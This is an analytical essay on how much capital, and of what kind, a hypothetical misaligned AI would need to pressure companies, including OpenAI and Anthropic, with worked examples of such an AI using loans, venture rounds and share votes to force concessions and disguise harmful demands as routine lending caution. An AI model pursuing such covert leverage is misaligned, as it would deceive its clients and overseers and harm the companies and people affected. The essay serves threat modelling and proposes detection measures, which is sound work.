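A company finances itself if it pays for new factories and research out of retained earnings, the profits it keeps instead of paying to shareholders. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*, the official flow-of-funds data, compares the money that companies generate with what they invest. For most of the past two decades, non-financial companies as a group generated about as much as they spent on buildings, equipment and stocks of goods, or more. (The measure adds depreciation to retained profits, because depreciation lowers reported profit without using cash.)

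Since the mid-1990s, these companies have also retired more shares than they issued in nearly every year, through buybacks and cash takeovers, so the American stock market has on balance paid money to investors rather than raised it from them. Companies in the S&P 500 spent about $940 billion on buybacks in 2024. New listings had raised $257 billion in 2026 by August, the most since 2021, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

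The totals hide large differences between companies. Suppose an AI could somehow hold the share price of the $200 billion company 20% too low, so that the market values it at $160 billion. If the company has to raise $10 billion by selling shares, the buyers get

10 ÷ (160 + 10) ≈ 5.9%

of a company that is really worth $210 billion, or about $12.4 billion of value for $10 billion. The existing shareholders lose the difference, $2.4 billion. A company that finances itself doesn't have to sell. If it has $10 billion to spare, it can buy back its own shares at the low price, which transfers $2.5 billion from the shareholders who sell to those who stay.

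When the cost of capital rises, a company that funds itself from retained earnings has no lender or new investor to force it to drop its weakest projects and return the cash, even though its shareholders could earn more by investing that money elsewhere. A founder with a majority of the votes can also ignore a low share price, as long as the company's cash flow covers its spending.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

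The developers of advanced AI are obvious targets for a misaligned AI, which might want to change how they train or release models. Two of the largest developers have rules that give investors unusually little power.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. After a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation owned 26%, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to Fried and Reiter. These stakes may have changed since, but the foundation's rights don't depend on owning a majority. It alone appoints the directors, and it can veto some major transactions and any change to the company's public purpose.

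OpenAI's shareholders other than its foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any year if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. At the 2025 stakes, Microsoft alone could have blocked a removal, since it held about 36% of the shares outside the foundation (27% of the company out of 74%). The foundation can fill the empty seats with its own choices. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

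These rights existed in a similar form in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they didn't keep the board in control. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back and all but one of the remaining directors agreed to step down. Fried and Reiter compare this to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on social issues. In 2021 the directors announced an end to sales by the company's Israeli licensee, and Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling indefinitely. In both cases, people without the final legal say found another way to get what they wanted.

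Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with details from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
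| F (one share) | A company that seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns roughly 1.4% of the company, so four people with about 6% of the equity can outvote everyone else. If no four founders agree, the share's votes follow those of Class A, which gives a large outside shareholder more influence. The share disappears after there have been fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days.

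The trust has five seats, one of them vacant in October, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it influences the company mainly by choosing and advising directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders' share determines who fills the other board seats. Before the listing, preferred shareholders had elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

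Anthropic's original rules let a large majority of shareholders overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust by changing it without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust called this a failsafe in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), but never published the size of the majority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing for the listing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

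Large stakes therefore carry few votes. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic before the listing, worth roughly $135 billion, and that a contract capped its stake at 15%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says Amazon invested $8 billion through notes that convert into non-voting shares. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares if either company sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but the buyer still can't outvote the founders.

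An AI trying to influence Anthropic would do better to persuade four founders or three trustees than to buy shares. Both groups probably use AI systems, including Anthropic's own, in their work, but using a system to summarise documents is very different from following its advice on whom to appoint.

Anthropic is less well protected financially. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the listing raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). But it had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), and the cash covers about a quarter of that. Revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, may grow enough to pay for the rest. If it doesn't, the founders will need more money from investors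 or lenders, who can set conditions before providing it.

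## Loans and new funding for companies that need cash

Investors barely change a company's cost of capital by selling its existing shares, but they can stop a project or close the business by refusing it new money. Voting control doesn't help a founder whose company will run out of money next month. A company in this position needs the money by a certain date, perhaps to repay a loan or pay its staff. It negotiates the terms with the funder, who can ask for things that a buyer on a stock exchange can't. It may have few funders to choose from, because a lender needs weeks to study its accounts and many lenders avoid its industry.

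### When a refusal matters

A company will accept a funder's condition if going to the next-best funder would cost it more than complying. A funder therefore has influence when

extra interest + cost of delay > cost of complying

Suppose a battery maker needs $200 million for five years to finish a factory. An AI that runs a lending fund offers the money at 8% if the company drops a research project. The next-best lender would charge 9% and take three months longer. The extra interest comes to $2 million a year, or $10 million in total, and each month of delay costs $5 million in lost sales. Refusing the AI's offer therefore costs $25 million. If the project is worth less than that, the company should drop it.

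Making this demand costs the AI's clients very little, because if the company refuses, the AI can lend the $200 million to someone else at about the same rate. Rewarding a company costs them more. Lending it the $200 million at 2 percentage points below the market rate would cost the clients $4 million a year.

The AI's influence also depends on how many other lenders could act in time. Suppose ten lenders could, and each has a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The company's chance of getting at least one offer is

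1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If five of the ten lenders use the same misaligned AI and it refuses the loan for all of them, the company still has an 83% chance of getting one. If eight use it, the chance falls to 51%, and if all ten do, it falls to zero. An AI that controls half the available lenders therefore makes it only somewhat harder for the company to borrow, but one that controls nearly all of them can decide whether it gets a loan.

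### What a lender gains from a broken covenant

After a company has borrowed, the lender's influence comes mainly from covenants, conditions in the loan contract whose breach gives the lender extra rights. Some covenants require actions, such as sending accounts on time. Others forbid the borrower to sell a division or pay large dividends without permission. Financial covenants set limits on figures in the accounts, such as the ratio of debt to earnings. Lenders usually test these every quarter. Sidley's *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026) says the tests in private loans serve mainly as early warnings, which get the lender and borrower talking while the company can still fix the problem.

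If a company breaches a loan's terms, the lender can usually demand the whole loan back at once, even if the company has never missed a payment. Few companies could pay. Lenders rarely insist, and instead waive the breach in return for changes. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) found that between 10% and 20% of American non-financial companies reported a breach each year from 1996 to 2008, so lenders often had the chance to ask for changes.

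A 2009 draft by Nini and colleagues gives a typical example. In 2005 Digital Generation Systems breached a covenant that limited its debt. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by 1 percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on buildings and equipment. The company was far from bankruptcy and had very strong cash flows the following year.

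Struggling companies often cut spending without any pressure from lenders, which makes the lenders' influence hard to measure. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) addressed this by studying companies close to the limits in their loan contracts, using American loans from 1994 to 2005. A company with a net worth of $1.05 billion is much like one with $0.95 billion, but if both contracts require $1 billion, only the poorer company's lender can demand repayment. After a breach, a company's quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the value of its buildings and equipment, a 13% drop from its previous level.

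The cut in investment was 2.3% of capital at companies with a single lender, but only 0.3% at those that had borrowed from a large group. It was 1.7% at companies new to their lender and 0.2% at companies with a long-standing one. Chava and Roberts interpret this as lenders restraining managers they have less reason to trust. Group loans would also be less useful to a misaligned AI because other lenders normally have to approve changes to the contract.

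Lenders also influence who runs the company. In the draft by Nini and colleagues, the chance that a company forced out its chief executive was about 1.5% before a breach and roughly 4% in the quarter after it. Krispy Kreme, for example, replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as a concession to its lenders, according to Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge*. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano found in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after breaches, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

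Borrowers could escape these demands by repaying the loan with money from someone else, but few do. *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found that only 4% of companies left their lenders within six months of a breach, even though many got worse terms. New borrowing fell most at companies with no credit rating, which can't easily issue bonds instead. This fits the condition for influence, since the lenders' demands had the largest effect where other funding was expensive or unavailable.

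So far, lenders have mostly used this influence to get repaid. After companies breached their loan terms, their cash flow improved, and their shareholders earned about 5 percentage points a year more than comparable investments returned. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* reports that companies mainly cut jobs and closed sites where they were less productive or outside their main line of work. These findings are good evidence that lenders change companies' decisions, but weaker evidence that they could force a healthy company to do something that loses money.

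A misaligned AI could disguise a harmful demand as a lender's ordinary caution. *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) found that 32% of loan agreements between banks and listed companies explicitly limit capital spending. An AI that wanted a company to abandon a laboratory could demand a lower spending limit in return for waiving another loan term, and leave the managers to decide what to cut. But the managers might cut something else, and a limit that named the laboratory would attract more questions.

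Courts can punish lenders who abuse their power over a borrower. In the 1970s, lenders to the Texas clothing maker Farah warned its board that they might declare a default if William Farah returned as chief executive. The board chose someone else, and the company did badly. William Farah later regained control, and the company sued the lenders. In 1984 a Texas appeals court upheld an award of more than $18 million against them, partly because they had misled the board about what they intended to do.

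### Which borrowers still face strict lenders

Covenants are much weaker now than when most of these studies collected their data. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) reports that the share of American listed companies disclosing a breach each year fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. It attributes the fall mainly to lenders accepting later warnings of trouble in exchange for fewer false alarms. About 90% of large loans to heavily indebted companies had no regularly tested covenants in the first nine months of 2025, according to ABF Journal's *The Covenant Divide*. Smaller companies' loans still usually have them.

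Many of these smaller companies borrow through private credit, from investment funds that lend to them directly. If a company breaches the terms of its loan, the lender can sometimes demand more collateral, new money from the owners or the sale of parts of the company, and the breach can be the first step towards the lender taking the company over. But Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms* reports that these funds have been giving up regular tests of borrowers' finances to compete with banks.

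Competition between lenders also means that a large company that dislikes its lender's terms can often switch to another, as long as it does so before it gets into financial trouble. In 2025 companies used private credit to replace about $37.7 billion of loans that banks had arranged for groups of investors, and used loans of that kind to replace $28.2 billion of private credit, according to Chambers' *Private Credit 2026* (2026).

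Smaller borrowers may have fewer choices in future. Clients have been withdrawing money from private credit funds. *The Private Credit Market* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) reports that direct lending to companies received about 31% of the money private credit managers raised in early 2026, down from 58.4% in 2024. If fewer funds make such loans, each remaining fund will have more influence over its borrowers. An AI with this influence would still depend on its own clients, who could withdraw the money it needs for the next loan.

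### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Covenants apply only after a company has borrowed. The best evidence about refusing to lend at all comes from the coal industry. Over the past decade, many banks have adopted policies that limit or end their lending to coal mines and coal-fired power stations. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) estimates that these banks had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt.

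To measure the effect, they calculated how much each company depended on banks that later left:

exposure = sum over banks of (bank's share of the company's past financing × strictness of the bank's policy)

The shares come from 2009–2013, before most of the policies existed. A company that raised half its money from a bank with the strictest policy (scored 1) and half from a bank with no policy (scored 0) has an exposure of 0.5. Comparing companies of similar size in the same country helps separate the effect of the banks' policies from the effect of falling local demand for coal.

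A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's annual borrowing by about 20%. The clearest effect was that companies became less likely to raise any debt in a given year. Exposed companies didn't make up for the loss by finding new banks or issuing more shares. Exposure made no difference to power station closures before 2015, but after that, stations whose owners had one standard deviation more exposure were 41% more likely to close in a given year.

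These results differ sharply from those of past share boycotts, probably because coal companies depend heavily on bank debt and a new bank has to learn about a borrower before it lends. The number of banks that refuse also matters. Green and Vallee cite research on Operation Choke Point, an American government campaign in the 2010s that pressed some banks to drop certain customers. Those customers fully replaced the lost loans because only a few banks had dropped them. Another study found that banks' policies against mountaintop-removal mining had no effect and the banks apparently didn't follow them.

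The effect on total emissions is less certain. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons of emissions, down from one gigaton in the draft. Both figures rely on comparing companies that were more exposed to the policies with companies that were less exposed. If the less exposed companies generated more power to make up the shortfall, the total reduction would be smaller. World coal production was still growing when the draft appeared.

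The coal case suggests that lenders can shrink companies without owning shares in them if enough lenders refuse to lend. But the banks announced their policies publicly and had support from activists, investors and some regulators. A misaligned AI would need about as many lenders to refuse, either without a public cause or with one that happened to suit its aim. If banks used the same AI to assess borrowers, enough of them might refuse without any bank adopting a policy.

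### A start-up with six months of cash

Young companies that lose money usually can't get large bank loans, so they sell shares to venture capital funds. These funds invest in stages, often a year or two apart, and can refuse to invest more at each stage. They also normally get a veto over major decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares.

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 such investments in 119 companies in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). The contracts allocated votes, board seats and claims on profits separately, and often made them depend on the company's results. Investors gained control if the company did badly, and founders kept or regained it if the company did well. The investors had a majority of the board in about a quarter of cases and the founders in about one in seven. In most of the others, neither side had a majority,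 so outside directors could decide a dispute.

Suppose a start-up has $12 million in cash and spends $2 million a month. Only one investor, an AI that runs a venture fund, is willing to lead its next funding round, which means setting the price and terms that smaller investors then accept. The AI offers $30 million for 25% of the company, so the existing shareholders would keep shares worth $90 million.

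If the founders refuse, they think they have a 50% chance of finding another lead investor in time, on terms that would leave the existing shareholders with $60 million. Otherwise they would have to sell the business for $10 million. On average, refusing leaves the existing shareholders with

0.5 · 60 + 0.5 · 10 = $35 million

The existing shareholders should therefore accept any condition that costs them less than $55 million. The AI could ask the start-up to buy computing services from a favoured supplier, replace its head of research or stop working on a product. If a second investor were ready to sign on terms worth $85 million to them, the limit would drop to $5 million.

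The AI's bargaining position improves as the company runs out of cash. With two months of cash left, the chance of finding another investor might be only 10%. Refusing would then be worth $15 million to the existing shareholders, so they should accept a condition that costs them up to $75 million. The founders can protect themselves by looking for money earlier or cutting costs. If they halved their spending, the $12 million would last a year.

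The AI's clients would also lose money. If a condition lowers the company's value by $20 million, the fund's 25% stake loses $5 million. But a venture fund expects many of its investments to fail, so its clients would struggle to tell this loss from bad luck.

An AI that invests in a company can keep its influence by paying in instalments and taking a board seat. Its refusal to invest in the next round would also hurt the company more than a stranger's would, because outsiders would assume that an existing investor knows something bad about the company.

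More recent research confirms that investors' control grows over time. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, 2020) found that founders typically control the board at first. Later an independent director often holds the deciding vote, and after further funding rounds investors tend to take control. Investors also replace founders. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Matt Marx, 2018) found that this improved results on average, after accounting for the fact that companies in trouble are the most likely to change leaders.

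Founders have also gained bargaining power as more money has become available to private companies. Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa argue in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020) that changes in American securities law contributed to this. A founder with several eager investors can refuse most of the usual controls, so an AI investor would have the most influence over companies that other investors don't want.

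### The money trust

A small group of funders has also had power over very large companies. In the early twentieth century, American railways and manufacturers raised much of their money by selling bonds and shares through a few New York banks, led by J. P. Morgan & Co. A congressional committee under Arsène Pujo investigated this "money trust" and reported in 1913 that partners and directors of Morgan's firm and a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies. Together these companies had more than $22 billion in resources or capital, when the whole country produced about $40 billion of goods and services a year.

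The bankers owned only a small part of these companies. They had influence because railways regularly had to sell large bond issues and few banks could find enough buyers. The leading banks also avoided competing for each other's customers, so a railway that quarrelled with its banker might not find another bank to sell its bonds. The committee didn't think the banks needed a formal agreement to do this, because the bankers sat on the same boards, bought parts of each other's bond issues and shared an interest in keeping things as they were. Copies of an AI might also coordinate without an agreement, though the bankers had the advantage of knowing each other personally.

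The committee's figures show who held which positions, but not how often bankers changed a company's decisions. Later research suggests that the relationship benefited the companies, or at least their shareholders. J. Bradford De Long estimated in *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?* (1991) that having a Morgan partner on the board was associated with a share price about 30% higher. The partners may have improved management or reduced competition between companies.

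In *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early Twentieth Century United States* (2017), Carola Frydman and Eric Hilt studied a law that stopped bankers from sitting on the boards of railways whose securities they sold. They found that after the law took effect in 1921, railways with close ties to their bankers invested less and paid more for outside funding. Those bankers had evidently been hard to replace, which would also have made it costly for a railway to defy them.

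### Microsoft and OpenAI

A funder can also be hard to replace because it supplies something besides money. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it in computing power, and OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Yet Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and learned that the board was dismissing Sam Altman only minutes before it did so.

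Microsoft couldn't overrule the directors, but it could offer their staff jobs. Three days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Microsoft told OpenAI's other employees they could have jobs there too, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave. If they had left, OpenAI's board would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, whose main supplier of computing power had become its closest rival.

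Microsoft probably influenced the board's retreat, but it is hard to say how much. 700 people are more likely to resign if one employer will take them all and has the computers they need, and hardly any other company could have made that offer within three days. But the employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nadella also said that Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI, and he never publicly threatened to cut off its computing power.

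Microsoft's influence over OpenAI later weakened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, then gave it up in 2024. OpenAI also signed large computing contracts with other suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon.

An AI that managed only an investment fund couldn't have done what Microsoft did, because it would have had no jobs or computing power to offer. An AI that helped a cloud company decide both where to invest and which customers got scarce computing power would be in a much stronger position.

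### Borrowing to build data centres

The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, so lenders had little influence over them. In 2026 Alphabet and Meta began to invest more cash than their operations bring in (negative free cash flow), according to Bloomberg figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Together with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, they have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, including about $1.3 trillion on leases. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and some payments are decades away.

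Bonds cover part of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

A single bond buyer gains very little influence from all this borrowing. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for about $125 billion. Investors often ask for more than they expect to get, but on paper Meta could have lost three-quarters of the orders and still sold every bond. Suppose an AI directs 5% of the money that would normally buy such an issue, and its refusal to buy raises the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points. Meta would pay an extra $15 million a year, which is trivial for a company that earns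 tens of billions.

The companies are more exposed when lenders across the whole market change their minds. If all lenders wanted an extra percentage point of interest, $305 billion of bonds would cost about $3 billion more a year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. If many bond funds used the same AI model and its forecasts for data centres worsened, they might all stop buying at once, which could slow construction across the industry. But to get a particular decision out of one company, the AI would have to make an open demand, as in a boycott of shares.

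Individual lenders matter more to the smaller companies that build data centres and rent them out, but a project may still go ahead if one lender refuses. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle's share price fell, but the company said that the developer had chosen a different partner and that the project was on schedule.

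An AI that controlled investment capital could gain more influence over the large companies if they ran short of cash and had to negotiate directly with a few funders. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before the other large companies' did, and Oracle expects it to stay negative until 2028. IT之家 reports that Oracle plans to reduce its initial costs through credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. If a bond buyer refuses to lend, Oracle can borrow the same dollars from another, but it can't replace a supplier of scarce chips. If Oracle depended on one supplier for both chips and credit, an AI that made that supplier's lending decisions could demand far more from Oracle than an AI that bought Oracle's bonds.

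## What share and what kind of capital would be enough

How much money an allocator needs to influence a company depends on the form of the money. The table gives a rough threshold for each form, where "enough" means enough to make a company change a decision.

| Kind of capital | Share needed | Of what total | What blocks it | How sure the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held in an index fund | 20–25%, plus at least a third of the rest | Votes cast at one company | Separate voting staff, clients who choose how to vote, disclosure rules | The arithmetic is certain, but nobody has tested it with an aim that other shareholders oppose |
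| Shares sold or shunned | Over 80%, or perhaps 20% if giving in is cheap | All investors' money | Other investors, who buy the shares | Low, because estimates of the effect differ a hundredfold |
| Active minority stake | 5–10%, occasionally far less | One company's shares | Other shareholders, founders with extra votes | Good for profitable demands, untested for harmful ones |
| Controlling stake | Over 50%, or 20–30% if the other holders are small | One company's votes | Poison pills, founders, the price of buying so many shares | Certain at 50%, a rule of thumb below that |
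| Loans with covenants | The main loan, or nearly all the offers | Loans one company can get before its deadline | Rival lenders, weak covenants, courts | Good for companies that breach their terms, weaker for healthy ones |
| Lead venture funding | The only offer | Offers to one start-up before its cash runs out | A second investor, founders who cut costs | Good for the contract terms, but the size of the concession is a guess |
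| Permanent capital in any of these forms | The same share, for longer | The same total | Boards, trustees and courts, which can remove the AI | Good for human investors, with no AI case to test it |

The dollar amount matters as much as the percentage. Buying 80% of the world's listed shares would cost about $120 trillion at current prices, while a start-up's only funding offer might be $30 million.

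Even the holdings of the largest index managers are uncertain. *Say on pay 2025 proxy voting review of large asset managers* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street own 15–16% of the S&P 500, while *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports that they own roughly 20% of the American market. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, the three managers would need a third of the other votes to win a majority if they own 20% of the shares, and 38% if they own 15–16%.

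What counts as control below 50% is partly a convention. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) lists cut-offs of 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 50% in earlier research. A stake's power also depends on the sizes of the other stakes. If three shareholders own 40%, 30% and 30% of a company, any two of them can win a vote, so the largest has no more power than the others. A 30% stake gives much more power when all the other stakes are tiny.

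### Steering the economy or a few companies

An AI that wanted to steer the whole economy would need influence over thousands of companies at once. In June 2025, the world's listed companies worth at least $1 billion had a combined value of nearly $120 trillion, according to *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* (Bua, Dosi and colleagues, 2026). Buying a quarter of each company would cost about $30 trillion. The 426 asset managers in the paper's data held $46 trillion of these shares, or 39.1%. The four largest (BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Fidelity) held 15%, up from 8.9% in 2013.

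The same few managers also own large stakes in most big companies. Bua and colleagues examined 678 large North American companies and counted the pairs of companies in which the same manager owned more than 5% of each. The number rose from about 130,000 in 2013 to 180,000 in 2025, or from 57% to 78% of all pairs.

The best-known study of concentrated ownership also follows chains of companies that own each other. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, used 2007 data on 43,060 multinational companies and their direct and indirect owners. In the simplest version of their method, a shareholder with more than half of a company controls all its revenue, and the other shareholders control none. Shareholder i's total is

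control of i = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · (revenue of j + control of j)

where Cᵢⱼ is 1 if i owns more than half of company j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a family owns 60% of a company with revenue of $100 million, and that company owns 55% of another with revenue of $200 million. The family controls $300 million of revenue, although its share of the two companies corresponds to only $126 million.

By this measure, 737 shareholders had 80% of the control over the multinationals' revenue. A core of 147 companies that largely owned each other had nearly 40%. Three-quarters of the core were financial firms. Versions of the method that left minority shareholders with some control gave similar results.

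The measure treats holdings as control, although many of the top shareholders held shares for clients. Barclays ranked first, probably because it then owned a large manager of index funds, which it sold two years later. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th and went bankrupt the following year. Faust (2014) objects in *Global Corporate Control* that institutional investors don't all want the same things and don't always have the will or energy to influence managers. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc.

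Recent votes support the objection. Morningstar found that the ten largest American asset managers vote very differently from the next 40 on shareholder proposals. Goswami reports that in contests for board seats in 2025, BlackRock backed 14% of the challengers' candidates, State Street 11% and Vanguard 8.6%.

Mizuno and colleagues ranked shareholders by their chance of casting the deciding votes at each company, weighted by revenue. BlackRock came first when they counted only direct holdings. When they credited BlackRock's votes to its own shareholders, it fell to 31,340th, and governments took seven of the top 20 places. The first ranking is more relevant to a misaligned AI, because an AI that cast BlackRock's votes would keep them until somebody at BlackRock, or one of its owners or clients, noticed a problem and stepped in.

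A misaligned AI might care about only a few companies, such as those that supply its computing power, and influencing them takes far less money. Tokyo Electron, for example, makes machines that chip factories need. Its largest shareholder, BlackRock, owns 7.42%, and the nine largest together own about 36%, according to *Common ownership around the world* (2026). An AI that directed 10% of the shares would have more votes than any one of these shareholders, but it would still need the support of several of them to win a vote.

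### What $10 billion could change

Suppose a misaligned AI can put $10 billion into one company. In a share fund with a 2% limit on tracking error, a single bet can be about 6.7% of the fund, so the fund would have to hold

$10 billion ÷ 6.7% ≈ $150 billion

An AI that controlled $10 billion in an index fund could not change companies by itself. It would hold 0.017% of every company in the $60 trillion American market, close to the 0.02% of Exxon that Engine No. 1 owned. Like Engine No. 1, it would need the largest asset managers to agree with it.

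If the fund put all the money into the $200 billion company, it would buy 5% of the shares. With a price multiplier of 1 to 2 and a dividend yield of 4%, the purchase would lower the required return by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points and the company's hurdle rate by less than 0.1 points, which would change very few projects. Researchers have measured the multiplier and how hurdle rates respond, but the estimate also assumes that the dividend yield is 4% and that clients leave the money in place for years. To punish the company, the fund could sell only the shares it would already hold, worth about $500 million.

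The 5% stake also carries votes. If 80% of shares were voted, the AI would need 47% of the other votes cast to win a majority, so it could probably pass a change that other shareholders like. It might not need a vote at all, because activists still win most of their board seats through settlements, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (2026).

Smaller companies are easier to influence. In July 2025 the data-centre company Core Scientific agreed to a $9 billion takeover by CoreWeave. The hedge fund Two Seas, which owned just over 6% of Core Scientific, campaigned against the price, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Seas Capital threatens proxy fight over CoreWeave–Core Scientific deal*. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025) reported that the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis also opposed the deal, and shareholders rejected it in October.

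At the bid price, a 6% stake was worth about $540 million, so $10 billion would pay for 18 stakes of that size. The vote and the stake are on record, but we can only guess how much Two Seas changed the result. Its demand was also easy to support, since every shareholder wanted a better price.

Outright control costs more. Assuming a buyer has to pay 30% above the market price, $10 billion buys 51% of a company worth about $15 billion. The AI could then change almost any decision for as long as it kept the stake, within limits set by the law and the company's lenders. Few share funds have mandates that would allow such a purchase.

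The same money buys very little at a leading AI developer. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company listed in November 2026. At the $83 offer price, that is roughly 0.7% of the company. The shares carry no vote on general matters, and the purchase reduced Google's existing financing commitment by the same amount.

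Anthropic's suppliers also have rights under their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. These rights could matter more than shares, but Zinner notes that their existence doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Blue Owl's refusal to fund Oracle's Michigan data centre didn't stop the project, though it may have made it more expensive. The firm had planned to arrange up to $10 billion and also invest in the project, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle’s $10B Michigan data center faces funding uncertainty*. Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors also balked at the risks. But in April 2026, about four months after Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl was out, the developer, Related Digital (2026), announced financing for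 what was now a $16 billion project, and construction was on schedule. Blackstone provided equity, and funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO led the lending.

Funding a project that nobody else would fund is more effective than refusing to fund one that others will, as Berk and van Binsbergen point out. Suppose an AI runs an insurer's $150 billion portfolio and lends $10 billion to an unprofitable data centre at 2 percentage points below the market rate. The discount costs the insurer $200 million a year, or 0.13% of the portfolio. That would hardly show in its returns, and the data centre could operate for decades. This example assumes that the insurer's staff and regulators would accept such a large loan to one borrower. An outside valuer could spot the discount immediately by comparing the loan with similar ones.

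The AI could instead divide the money into 50 loans of $200 million, like the one to the battery maker. At the lower breach rates of recent years, two or three of these borrowers would break a loan term each year. With the same $10 billion, the AI could lead more than 300 venture rounds of $30 million. Either way, it could demand a major concession only from companies with no other funder. A start-up could escape this dependence at its next funding round, usually a year or two later. Nobody has measured how many companies have no other funder.

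An AI without permanent capital can lose any of this influence early if investors withdraw their money after losses. Permanent capital wouldn't give the AI more votes or a larger effect on prices, but it would let the AI wait for a borrower to run short of cash, or for the second annual meeting needed to replace a staggered board.

### Three changes that would lower the thresholds

If a single model directed a quarter of the shares that asset managers hold, it would control about 10% of a typical large company, which is more than BlackRock owns of Tokyo Electron. No individual fund would need to exceed its limits. The effect on lending could be larger, because every offer a borrower receives might come from the same model.

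Some large managers are dividing up their votes, which makes voting power less concentrated. *The Big Three Shift Approach to Stewardship* describes how BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are each splitting their voting staff into two groups with separate policies. Goswami (2025), in *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era*, reports that all three also let some individual investors choose how to vote. But two groups that consult the same AI model may still vote alike.

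It would be a warning sign if unrelated funds began to trade or vote alike after adopting the same model, especially if they all changed their trades or votes when the supplier updated the model. Regulators already receive records of many funds' holdings and votes, so they could look for this pattern if funds also had to disclose which models they use.

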